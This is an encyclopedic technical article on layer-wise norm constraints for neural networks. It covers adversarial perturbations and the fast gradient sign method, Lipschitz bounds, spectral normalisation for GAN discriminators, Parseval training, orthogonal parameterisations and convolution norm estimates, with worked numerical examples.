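# Layer-wise norm constraints for robust and generative neural networks

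## Perturbations, matrix norms and the layer-by-layer bound

A layer-wise norm constraint limits how much each layer of a neural network may amplify a change in its input. A layer usually multiplies its input vector by a matrix of trained numbers (the weights), adds a trained vector (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function (the activation) to each coordinate of the result. A norm of the weight matrix caps the layer's amplification. Because the layers are applied in sequence, their caps multiply to give a cap for the whole network. Keeping every norm small during training therefore keeps the network's output from changing much when its input changes slightly. Researchers have wanted this mainly for classifiers that someone might try to fool with altered inputs, and for generative models whose training is prone to break down.

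### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of these perturbations to Biggio and colleagues, who evaded support vector machines and neural networks at test time. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Given an image $x$ and a wrong label, they looked for the shortest vector $r$ such that the network assigns that label to $x + r$ and every pixel value of $x + r$ stays between 0 and 1. The exact search is too hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted combination of the length of $r$ and the network's loss. This method found an adversarial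 example for every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. One of their small classifiers of handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

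Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a small change. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes. Szegedy and colleagues minimised this norm; a change of 0.058 per pixel over the 784 pixels of a digit image has a length of about 1.6. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a practical reason for preferring it. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier's output to change when every pixel moves by less than that.

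The difference between a perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ sizes grows with the number of input coordinates. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) explains that a change of $\epsilon$ in each of $d$ coordinates has $\ell_\infty$ size $\epsilon$ but $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For a digit image and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the $\ell_2$ length is 7. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it refers to.

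Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that an attack can be simple. Suppose a single linear unit has output $w^\top x$ and each input coordinate can change by at most $\epsilon$. The worst perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves each coordinate in the direction that raises the output. This increases the output by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If there are $n$ weights with average magnitude $m$, the increase is $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by at most $\epsilon$. On a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, this attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error to 99%. For deeper networks, they replaced $w$ with the gradient of the loss and called the result the fast gradient sign method.

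### Generator and discriminator

The generative models that matter most for norm constraints come in pairs of networks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into a sample such as an image, against a discriminator $D$, which takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. (Some later versions call the discriminator a critic.) The two play a game over one quantity:

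$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

In practice, training alternates between updates of $D$ and updates of $G$. According to the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026), the advantage of the discriminator is that it turns the intractable problem of estimating a probability density from unlabelled data into an ordinary supervised one. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to perturbing an input to cause an error.

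The generator learns only from the derivative of the discriminator's output with respect to the sample. If real and generated samples occupy separate regions, some discriminator tells them apart perfectly and has a derivative of zero. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the generator's training then stops. Goodfellow's group described a milder form of this problem in 2014. Early in training, the discriminator rejects crude samples so confidently that the generator's loss goes flat, so they had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The derivative can also be too large. The ideal discriminator's score, before conversion to a probability, is the difference between two log-densities, and Miyato and colleagues note that the derivative of this difference can be unbounded.

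### The Lipschitz constant of a layer

Both problems concern how fast an output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, for stated norms:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_p}{\|x - x'\|_p}.$$

Here $p$ is 2 or $\infty$, and the same norm is used for input and output. "All pairs" includes inputs that look nothing like the data, so keeping the constant small is a strict requirement.

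For a linear layer $x \mapsto Wx + b$ the calculation is short, and Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, set it out in general form. The bias cancels in the difference of two outputs. Writing $a = x - x'$, what remains is

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(Wx+b) = \sup_{a \neq 0} \frac{\|Wa\|_p}{\|a\|_p} = \|W\|_p,$$

which is the definition of the matrix norm induced by the vector norm. A convolution is also a linear map, so the same identity holds for a convolutional layer once one writes it out as a (very large) matrix.

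For $\ell_2$, the induced norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of $W$. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, so the largest is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. For $\ell_\infty$, suppose no coordinate of $a$ exceeds 1 in size. Output coordinate $i$ is $\sum_j W_{ij}a_j$, which is at most $\sum_j |W_{ij}|$ in size and reaches that value when each $a_j$ is $\pm 1$ with the same sign as $W_{ij}$. The induced norm is therefore the largest 1-norm of any row. The argument is the same as for the attack on the linear unit, with one row of $W$ in place of $w$.

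Row sums also take less computation than a singular value, because they need only one pass over the entries of the matrix, whereas a singular value needs an iterative estimate.

### One matrix worked through

Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are 45 and 5, and their square roots are the singular values of $W$.

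| Quantity | Value | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value (spectral norm) | 6.71 | Growth in Euclidean length, for any input change |
| Smallest singular value | 2.24 | The same growth from below: no change grows by less |
| Row 1-norms | 3 and 9 | Change in each output coordinate when no input coordinate moves by more than 1; the larger is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $W$ |
| Row 2-norms | 3 and 6.40 | Change in each output coordinate when the input moves by Euclidean length 1 |
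| Frobenius norm (root of the sum of squared entries) | 7.07 | The spectral norm, from above |

The input change $(1, 1)$ produces the output change $(3, 9)$. Its length grows from 1.41 to 9.49, a factor of 6.71, and its largest coordinate grows from 1 to 9. This direction is the worst for this matrix in both norms. The change $(1, -1)$ produces $(3, -1)$, and its length grows by a factor of only 2.24.

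Each row 2-norm limits only one output coordinate. Several coordinates can move at once, which is why the spectral norm (6.71) exceeds the larger row norm (6.40). The gap is small here, but a matrix with $n$ identical rows of 2-norm 1 has spectral norm $\sqrt{n}$. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Parseval Networks* that limits on row 2-norms fail to control the spectral norm unless the rows are orthogonal. The row 2-norms do determine the Frobenius norm, because their squares add up to the sum of the squared singular values: $9 + 41 = 45 + 5 = 50$. The Frobenius norm is a safe upper bound on the spectral norm, but it can be loose. For the $n \times n$ identity matrix, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{n}$.

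Bounding one norm by 1 also does not guarantee that the other is at most 1. Dividing $W$ by 6.71 brings its spectral norm to 1, but the larger row 1-norm is then 1.34, so the layer can still increase the largest coordinate change by up to 34%.

### From one layer to the whole network

Let $h_k = \rho(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$ be the output of layer $k$, with activation $\rho$, and let $h'_k$ be the same quantity for a perturbed input. If $\rho$ is 1-Lipschitz, it cannot widen the gap between the two, so

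$$\|h_k - h'_k\|_p \le \|W_k(h_{k-1} - h'_{k-1})\|_p \le \|W_k\|_p \, \|h_{k-1} - h'_{k-1}\|_p.$$

Applying this from the last layer back to the first gives the product bound

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(f) \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_p,$$

which *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) states for fully connected and convolutional networks under any choice of $p$-norm. The condition on activations is mild. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, put the sigmoid at 1/4 and the softmax at 1/2, correcting the value of 1 that earlier papers had given for both. Max pooling is harmless as well, at least where its windows do not overlap.

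Because the factors multiply, the bound can grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers of norm 1.5 allow an amplification of about 58, and ten layers of norm 2 allow 1,024. If every norm is at most 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz at any depth, meaning its output never changes by more than its input does. Residual blocks add their input to the output of their layers, so Gouk and colleagues bound each block by one plus the product of its layers' constants. Even when every layer has norm 1, this bound is 2 per block.

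The product is an upper bound, and often a loose one, because the vector that one layer stretches most may not come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For instance, applying the example matrix twice stretches a vector by a factor of at most 41.2, while the bound gives 45.

### The suggestion of 2013 and what followed

Szegedy and colleagues used this bound to explain the fragility they had found. They computed the norms of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and obtained 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000, leaving aside any normalisation layers, so the bound allows a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the output by nearly 800. They noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. But a small bound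 protects a prediction only if its margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, is large enough to absorb the movement that the bound still permits.

This led them to propose, in one sentence, penalising each layer's bound during training. They hoped to improve generalisation, meaning lower error on new data, rather than resistance to attack. Cisse and colleagues later noted that the 2013 paper included no experiment or algorithm for the idea and left open how to treat convolutional layers.

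*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes two hopes that grew out of the proposal. Researchers expect networks with smaller Lipschitz constants to resist adversarial attacks better, and they use norm control to stabilize the discriminator of a generative adversarial network. The first hope motivated Parseval networks, in which Cisse and colleagues tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1. Miyato and colleagues pursued the second. To see why a norm constraint could help, suppose a real and a generated sample lie half a unit apart. A 1-Lipschitz discriminator's scores for them can differ by at most 0.5, which is too little for near-certainty about both, so the discriminator should keep a usable slope where an unconstrained one would have a slope near zero. The constraint also rules out the unbounded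 derivatives.

A norm constraint reduces a network's expressiveness, the range of functions it can represent, which Szegedy and colleagues credited for the success of deep networks. For example, a 1-Lipschitz score cannot be 0 on one image and 10 on another two units away. It is less clear that classification has to suffer, because dividing all the scores by the same constant leaves the winning class unchanged. An early result was discouraging. In their work on the linear explanation of adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the 1-norm of the first layer's weights in a digit classifier. A coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training set, while weaker penalties let it train but brought no benefit. They attributed this to the penalty overestimating the damage an adversary can do. Twelve years later, Brau and colleagues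 describe Lipschitz-bounded layers inside increasingly expressive and accurate models, so the loss of expressiveness may depend a good deal on how one imposes the constraint.

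## Ways to constrain a layer's spectral norm

The methods in use all constrain the largest singular value of a weight matrix, but some are stricter than others. The least strict add a penalty to the training loss, so the final norm depends on how the optimisation goes. Stricter methods correct the matrix at every update, and the strictest use formulas that can only produce matrices within the limit. Stricter methods need more computation and can also restrict the layer more than intended, because several of them fix every singular value and not only the largest.

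### A penalty on the norm

In 2017 Yoshida and Miyato proposed adding the squared spectral norm of each layer to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \sigma_1(W_k)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector that $W$ stretches most, and $u_1$ the unit vector in the direction of $Wv_1$. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, so a step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $\sigma_1$ by $1 - \alpha\lambda$ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all of them. The example matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. If $\alpha\lambda = 0.01$, one step lowers $\sigma_1$ from 6.71 to 6.64.

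The penalty pushes the norm down, but the rest of the loss may push it up. Training settles where the two gradients balance, at a norm that depends on the data as well as on $\lambda$, so no choice of $\lambda$ guarantees a particular norm. Miyato and colleagues name this as the main difference from their own method, which sets the norm to a designated value. The penalty takes little compute, though, since it needs only $\sigma_1$, $u_1$ and $v_1$.

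### Power iteration and spectral normalisation

Power iteration finds those three quantities without computing the other singular values. It starts with a random vector and multiplies it by $W^\top$ and $W$ in turn, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. Every round multiplies the vector's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component along the direction with the largest singular value soon outweighs the rest.

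Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix by this estimate at every forward pass. The algorithm starts with a random vector $u$ for each layer and then, at each update, does the following:

1. Set $v \leftarrow W^\top u / \|W^\top u\|_2$ and then $u \leftarrow Wv / \|Wv\|_2$.
2. Estimate the norm as $\hat\sigma = u^\top W v$, and form $\bar W = W/\hat\sigma$.
3. Run the network with $\bar W$, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the stored matrix $W$, and update $W$.
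4. Keep $u$ as the starting vector for the next update.

One round per update is enough in practice, because $W$ changes little between updates and the old $u$ is already close to the right direction.

For the example matrix with starting vector $u = (1, 0)$, the first round gives $W^\top u = (3, 0)$, so $v = (1, 0)$. Then $Wv = (3, 4)$, whose length gives an estimate of 5, and $u$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. In the second round, $W^\top u = (5, 4)$, which rescales to $v = (0.781, 0.625)$. Then $Wv = (2.343, 6.247)$, and the estimate is 6.672. The true value is 6.708, and each further round cuts the remaining error by a factor of about 81.

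The estimate is never too high, because no pair of unit vectors makes $u^\top W v$ larger than $\sigma_1$, so dividing $W$ by the estimate leaves a norm of at least 1. In the example, this norm is 1.34 after the first round and 1.005 after the second. Miyato and colleagues tracked this error while training a discriminator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The layer norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, but two of the seven convolutional layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Seven layers that are each 5% over the limit could together amplify a change in their input by a factor of up to 1.41.

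The gradient in step 3 passes through the division, which adds a term along $u_1 v_1^\top$ whose size depends on the current batch. Miyato and colleagues interpret this term as a penalty on the leading singular direction, with a weight that adapts during training, that keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. The method adds little computation, and on images 48 pixels wide, training took almost the same time as without normalisation.

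Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm scales all its singular values by the same factor. The example matrix ends up with singular values of 1 and 0.33, so a change along $(1, -1)$ shrinks to a third of its length. If this happens in many layers, the network becomes much less responsive to changes in its input than the bound allows. An orthogonal layer avoids this because its singular values all equal 1.

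### Parseval training

Cisse and colleagues push every singular value of the hidden layers towards 1. After each ordinary gradient step, they apply a second update with a step size $\beta$:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W.$$

This is one descent step on a penalty proportional to $\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2$, which is zero when the rows of $W$ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Minimising the penalty fully after every update would take a lot of computation and could move the weights far from where the gradient step had put them.

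The update keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s - \beta s^3$, which raises values below 1 and lowers values above 1. Near 1, each step closes only a fraction $2\beta$ of the gap to 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, a singular value of 1.1 becomes 1.098. If training on the loss keeps increasing that value, it can stay above 1 indefinitely, so Parseval training makes the weight matrix approximately orthogonal but doesn't strictly limit its spectral norm.

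According to Cisse and colleagues, the matrix products take little compute for convolutional layers but can be slow for large fully connected ones. For those layers, they suggest updating a random subset $S$ of the rows each time, which reduces the computation to the order of $|S|^2 d$, where $d$ is the length of a row.

Parseval networks keep residual blocks from doubling a change in their input by replacing the sum with a weighted average, $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The network learns the weights, and after each gradient step the algorithm moves them to the nearest values that satisfy both conditions. The last layer has only ordinary weight decay, so the network need not be 1-Lipschitz even if every hidden layer is.

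Researchers disagree about whether to force all of a layer's singular values to 1. Miyato and colleagues object that this destroys the information in the spectrum, because the layer can no longer suppress features that training would otherwise weed out. On the other hand, the product of layer norms overstates the network's true Lipschitz constant less when no layer shrinks anything. The objection seems stronger for a discriminator, which needs only a usable gradient, than for a classifier whose predictions must be proven stable. In such a classifier, any unnecessary loss of sensitivity reduces the margin.

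### Rescaling and capping

A method can also leave a matrix alone until its norm exceeds a chosen limit. Gouk and colleagues apply the following correction after each gradient step:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max(1, \|W\|_2/\lambda)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest norm allowed, which need not be 1. A matrix within the limit is left unchanged, whereas spectral normalisation would scale a matrix of norm 0.5 up to 1. With $\lambda = 3$, the example matrix is multiplied by 0.447 and its singular values become 3 and 1. The network uses the corrected matrix directly, so no gradient has to pass through the division. The extra computation is again in estimating the norm, and if this is done by power iteration, the corrected matrix's norm can again be slightly above the limit.

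Rescaling shrinks the smaller singular value from 2.24 to 1, although it was already within the limit. Capping avoids this by factoring the matrix as $W = USV^\top$, where $S$ holds the singular values on its diagonal, and replacing each singular value $s_i$ with $\min(s_i, \lambda)$. The example matrix then has singular values 3 and 2.24. Among all matrices with spectral norm at most 3, the capped matrix is the closest to the original in the Frobenius norm. Capping requires the full set of singular values and vectors, and Miyato and colleagues rejected it as too computationally heavy for routine training. Capping only once every few hundred updates saves time, but the limit holds exactly only after each capping, and the norm can drift in between.

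### Formulas that respect the limit

A parameterisation lets the optimiser change a matrix $\theta$ freely and runs the network with $W = \Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ only produces matrices of spectral norm at most 1. Brau and colleagues point out that training has to evaluate $\Phi$ and differentiate through it for every layer on every pass. After training, one can usually store $\Phi(\theta)$ and discard $\theta$, so that the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

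Most of these formulas produce orthogonal matrices. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a PyTorch library that offers five of them for fully connected layers. Two of the five are textbook factorisations. Gram–Schmidt makes the columns perpendicular one at a time, and the Cholesky method factors $WW^\top + \varepsilon I$ as $LL^\top$ and solves $L\hat W = W$ for $\hat W$. The small $\varepsilon$ keeps the factorisation stable and leaves the singular values of $\hat W$ just below 1, within the bound.

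**Björck iteration** repeats the Parseval update with $\beta = \tfrac12$ until the matrix is nearly orthogonal. Each step changes a singular value $s$ to $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, which roughly squares its distance from 1 once it is close. Dividing the example matrix by its norm gives singular values of 1 and 0.33. The first does not change, and the second goes through 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998, then equals 1 to five decimal places at the sixth step. The result is a rotation by 26.6 degrees, the closest orthogonal matrix to the original. Boissin and colleagues give 12 to 25 as the usual number of steps.

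The initial division is necessary because one step would otherwise turn the singular value 6.71 into −141. A rough estimate of the norm is enough, though, because $1.5s - 0.5s^3$ lies between 0 and 1 for every $s$ from 0 to $\sqrt3$. Dividing by the first-round power estimate of 5 leaves a norm of 1.34, and a single Björck step brings it below 1. Stopping early therefore leaves the matrix less orthogonal but still keeps the norm within the limit. Luo and colleagues give a general series in powers of $I - W^\top W$, and the Björck step is its shortest version. Longer versions need fewer steps but more matrix products per step.

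**Matrix exponential.** Subtracting the transpose of $\theta$ gives a skew-symmetric matrix, $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, for which $A^\top = -A$. Its exponential is

$$\exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2!} + \frac{A^3}{3!} + \dots,$$

and this is orthogonal because $\exp(A)^\top = \exp(-A)$, which is the inverse of $\exp(A)$. Software has to cut the series off somewhere, and the limit then holds only approximately. Take the $2\times2$ matrix $A$ with rows $(0, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$, whose exponential is a rotation by one radian. Stopping after the squared term gives a matrix of norm 1.118, and stopping after the fifth power gives 1.0009. Boissin and colleagues divide $A$ by its spectral norm first, to prevent overflow. The exponential also reaches only the orthogonal matrices with determinant 1, which excludes mirror reflections.

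**Cayley transform.** This uses the same $A$ and replaces the infinite series with a matrix inverse:

$$\Phi(\theta) = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

The result is orthogonal up to rounding error, but the inversion can be a bottleneck for large layers. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue. In two dimensions, if $A$ has rows $(0, -a)$ and $(a, 0)$, the transform is a clockwise rotation by $2\arctan a$. This angle approaches 180 degrees as $a$ grows but never reaches it.

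*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) shows that the exponential and the Cayley transform are two ways to solve the same differential equation, in which a point $x$ moves with velocity $Ax$. Because $A$ is skew-symmetric, the velocity is always perpendicular to $x$, so the point's distance from the origin stays constant. Solving the equation exactly gives a matrix exponential. The simplest numerical step, $x + Ax$, moves the point in a straight line and increases its distance from the origin. Using the velocity at the midpoint between the start and end of the step keeps the distance constant and gives the Cayley transform of $A/2$, up to the sign of $A$.

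**Block reflectors.** The BRO layer (for block reflector orthogonal) starts from a matrix $\theta$ with more rows than columns and computes

$$\Phi(\theta) = I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top.$$

The product $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of $\theta$ span. Subtracting twice this projection from the vector reflects it, which preserves its length. If $\theta$ is the single column $(3, 4)$, the reflection matrix has rows $(0.28, -0.96)$ and $(-0.96, -0.28)$. Computing the reflection doesn't require truncating a series, and the matrix to invert has only as many rows as $\theta$ has columns. Every such reflection has −1 as an eigenvalue, so the Cayley transform cannot produce any of the matrices used in BRO layers.

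**Rescaling without orthogonality.** Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), by Prach and Lampert, give up orthogonality and keep the guarantee. They divide each column of $\theta$ by its own factor:

$$\Phi(\theta) = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \left|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\right|.$$

In the matrix $D - \theta^\top\theta$, every diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with that property has no negative eigenvalues, so $\Phi(\theta)$ never lengthens a vector. The calculation takes one matrix product and a set of row sums, with no iteration.

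How much AOL over-shrinks a matrix depends on how its columns relate. If they are perpendicular, the result is orthogonal. For the example matrix, both row sums are 45, so AOL divides by $\sqrt{45} = 6.71$, which happens to match exact spectral normalisation. But for three unit columns in a plane, 120 degrees apart, AOL divides by 1.41 when 1.22 would be enough, leaving a norm of 0.87. The *Orthogonium* library includes a multi-step version that tightens the result.

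**Residual blocks.** The same rescaling can bound a residual block together with its activation. Meunier and colleagues start from gradient descent. If $f$ is a convex function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, the step $x - h\nabla f(x)$ never increases the distance between two points as long as $h$ is between 0 and $2/L$. Choosing a gradient of the form $W^\top\rho(Wx + b)$, with a non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz activation $\rho$ such as ReLU, gives $L \le \|W\|_2^2$ and the convex potential layer:

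$$x \mapsto x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2} W^\top \rho(Wx + b).$$

With a single input and a single unit, this block has slope 1 where ReLU is off and −1 where it is on, so it preserves distances on each side of the kink. The whole block has Lipschitz constant 1, below the usual bound for a residual block. But the formula depends on a norm estimate, and if power iteration underestimates the norm, the step is too large and the guarantee fails. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) avoids this risk by using AOL's row sums instead: $x \mapsto x - 2\theta D^{-1}\rho(\theta^\top x + b)$.

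### Steps along the orthogonal matrices

The optimiser can also keep a matrix orthogonal without any formula inside the network. The weights start as an orthogonal matrix, and each update moves to another one. Brau and colleagues describe two stages. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss at $W$. The first stage removes the part of $G$ that would break orthogonality:

$$g = G - \tfrac12 W(W^\top G + G^\top W).$$

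A straight step along $-g$ would still leave the set of orthogonal matrices, just as a straight step along a tangent leaves a circle. The second stage is a retraction, which maps the step back onto the set. One choice is $W \leftarrow W\exp(-\alpha W^\top g)$, which keeps $W$ orthogonal because the exponent is skew-symmetric. The Cayley transform can replace the matrix exponential.

The retraction matters because small errors compound. In two dimensions, a straight-line step meant to rotate the weights by about 0.1 radian also multiplies every length by 1.005. After 1,000 such steps without retraction, the norm grows from 1 to about 145.

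With the retraction, the limit holds after every update, up to rounding error. The forward pass is the same as in an ordinary network, and the extra computation takes place in the optimiser. Cisse and colleagues considered such retractions in 2017 but judged them too computationally demanding for neural networks, so they used an approximate update. A later method, projUNN, reduces the computation by using a low-rank approximation of the gradient. It takes an unconstrained step and then replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

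Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that acts directly on a convolution kernel. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, replaces learned kernels with a combination of orthogonal matrices and fixed shifts of the image.

### Why convolutions are harder

A convolutional layer stores a small kernel and applies it at every position of an image. For $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels and a window of $h \times w$ pixels, the kernel has $c_{\text{out}} c_{\text{in}} h w$ numbers. The easiest way to assign it a norm is to reshape it into a matrix with $c_{\text{out}}$ rows and $c_{\text{in}}hw$ columns. Miyato and colleagues did this in spectral normalisation. (The tutorial by Brau and colleagues presents their method as dividing by the norm of the convolution itself, which is not what the original paper describes.)

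The norm of the reshaped matrix does not determine the norm of the convolution. The reshaped matrix maps one window to one output pixel, while the convolution maps the whole image to the whole output through overlapping windows, so one changed pixel affects several outputs. For example, the one-dimensional kernel $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt3$ has norm 1 as a one-row matrix, but convolving it with a long constant signal multiplies every value by $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. The kernel $(0, 1, 0)$ also has norm 1 as a one-row matrix, and its convolution has norm 1 too because it copies the input.

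The reshaped norm does confine the true norm to a range. Cisse and colleagues show that a one-dimensional convolution of width $2k+1$ has a norm of at most $\sqrt{2k+1}$ times the reshaped norm, because each input value appears in at most $2k+1$ windows. By the same argument, the factor is at most 3 for a $3\times3$ kernel on an image. It is at most 2 for a $4\times4$ kernel that moves two pixels at a time, because each pixel appears in four windows. The convolutional discriminator that Miyato and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has four of these $3\times3$ layers and three of these $4\times4$ layers. Setting every reshaped norm to 1 therefore bounds the product of the convolutions' true norms by $3^4 \times 2^3 = 648$ rather than 1. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote as a predefined constant factor. This factor may be harmless when the aim is stable training, but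 a robustness guarantee has to include it.

Parseval networks divide the output by $\sqrt{2k+1}$. This guarantees the norm bound but often constrains the layer more than necessary. For example, the kernel $(0, 1, 0)$ on its own copies the input, but with the division the layer shrinks the input to 0.58 of its norm.

**Fourier computation.** Sedghi, Gupta and Long showed how to compute a convolution's true singular values when the image wraps around at its edges (circular padding). A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves without changing its norm. For each wave, the convolution only multiplies the vector of channel values by a small complex matrix. The singular values of the whole convolution are those of all the small matrices together. For an image of $32 \times 32$ pixels with 64 channels in and out, the full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, while the Fourier method handles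 1,024 matrices of size $64 \times 64$. In the one-dimensional example, the small matrix at frequency $\omega$ is the single number $(1 + 2\cos\omega)/\sqrt3$, which reaches its maximum of 1.73 at $\omega = 0$.

The method also extends any dense-layer parameterisation to convolutions by applying $\Phi$ to each frequency's matrix, as Cayley and BRO convolutions do. Converting the result back would give a kernel as large as the image, so these layers multiply in the frequency domain instead. Brau and colleagues count one forward and one inverse transform per layer, in both training and inference. Boissin and colleagues consider the complex arithmetic prohibitive for images of $224 \times 224$ pixels.

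**Explicit kernels.** Another approach builds a kernel that is orthogonal from the start. Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) composes small orthogonal convolutions, such as $1\times2$ and $2\times1$, into one larger kernel. *Orthogonium*'s default layer extends BCOP to strides, dilation and grouped channels. Ordinary convolution code can run the finished kernel. In its developers' tests on ImageNet with 256 images per batch, the layer took at most 1.13 times as long to run as an unconstrained convolution.

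Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), by Singla and Feizi, applies the matrix exponential to a convolution. The original code doesn't compute the resulting kernel, but convolves each input again for every term of the series. The network repeats this work whenever it runs, and training has to store an intermediate image for each term. Boissin and colleagues compute the kernel of the exponential once per update and reduce the number of terms from six to three or four. This saves more memory than time, because the explicit kernel is larger than the original and standard software handles large kernels less efficiently.

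**Bounds from above.** Power iteration also works on the true convolution if one replaces the two matrix products with the convolution and its transpose. The estimate is still too low, and a certificate computed from it claims more robustness than the network has. Gram iteration errs in the safe direction. It multiplies matrices where power iteration multiplies a vector:

$$G_0 = W, \qquad G_{k+1} = G_k^\top G_k, \qquad \|W\|_2 \le \|G_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

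The singular values of $G_k$ are those of $W$ raised to the power $2^k$, so the largest increasingly dominates the Frobenius norm, which can never fall below it. On the example matrix, whose spectral norm is 6.7082, the two methods close in from opposite sides:

| Round | Power iteration (from below) | Gram iteration (from above) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 5.0000 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.6718 | 6.7083 |

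Each Gram step requires a full matrix product. For a convolution with circular padding, the steps can run on the small Fourier matrices, and later work by Delattre and colleagues extends the bound to zero padding. In *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, Araujo (2021) used the repeating pattern of entries in a convolution's matrix to derive a different upper bound, and used that bound to regularise convolutional networks during training.

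### Everything between the weight matrices

A network with perfectly controlled weights can still have a large Lipschitz constant, because other operations also amplify changes in their input. Batch normalisation is the most common example. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor. At test time, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learned factor of 1 has every change multiplied by 10. *Orthogonium* replaces batch normalisation with centring, which only subtracts the running mean and so leaves the differences between outputs unchanged.

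For residual connections, the library offers weighted averages like those of Parseval networks and several alternatives. One alternative splits the channels into two halves, transforms one half and leaves the other unchanged. If the transformation is 1-Lipschitz, the whole block is too, but only because each half of the input goes to just one branch. If two 1-Lipschitz branches both receive the full input and the layer concatenates their outputs, the bound Luo and colleagues prove for concatenation limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to $\sqrt2$.

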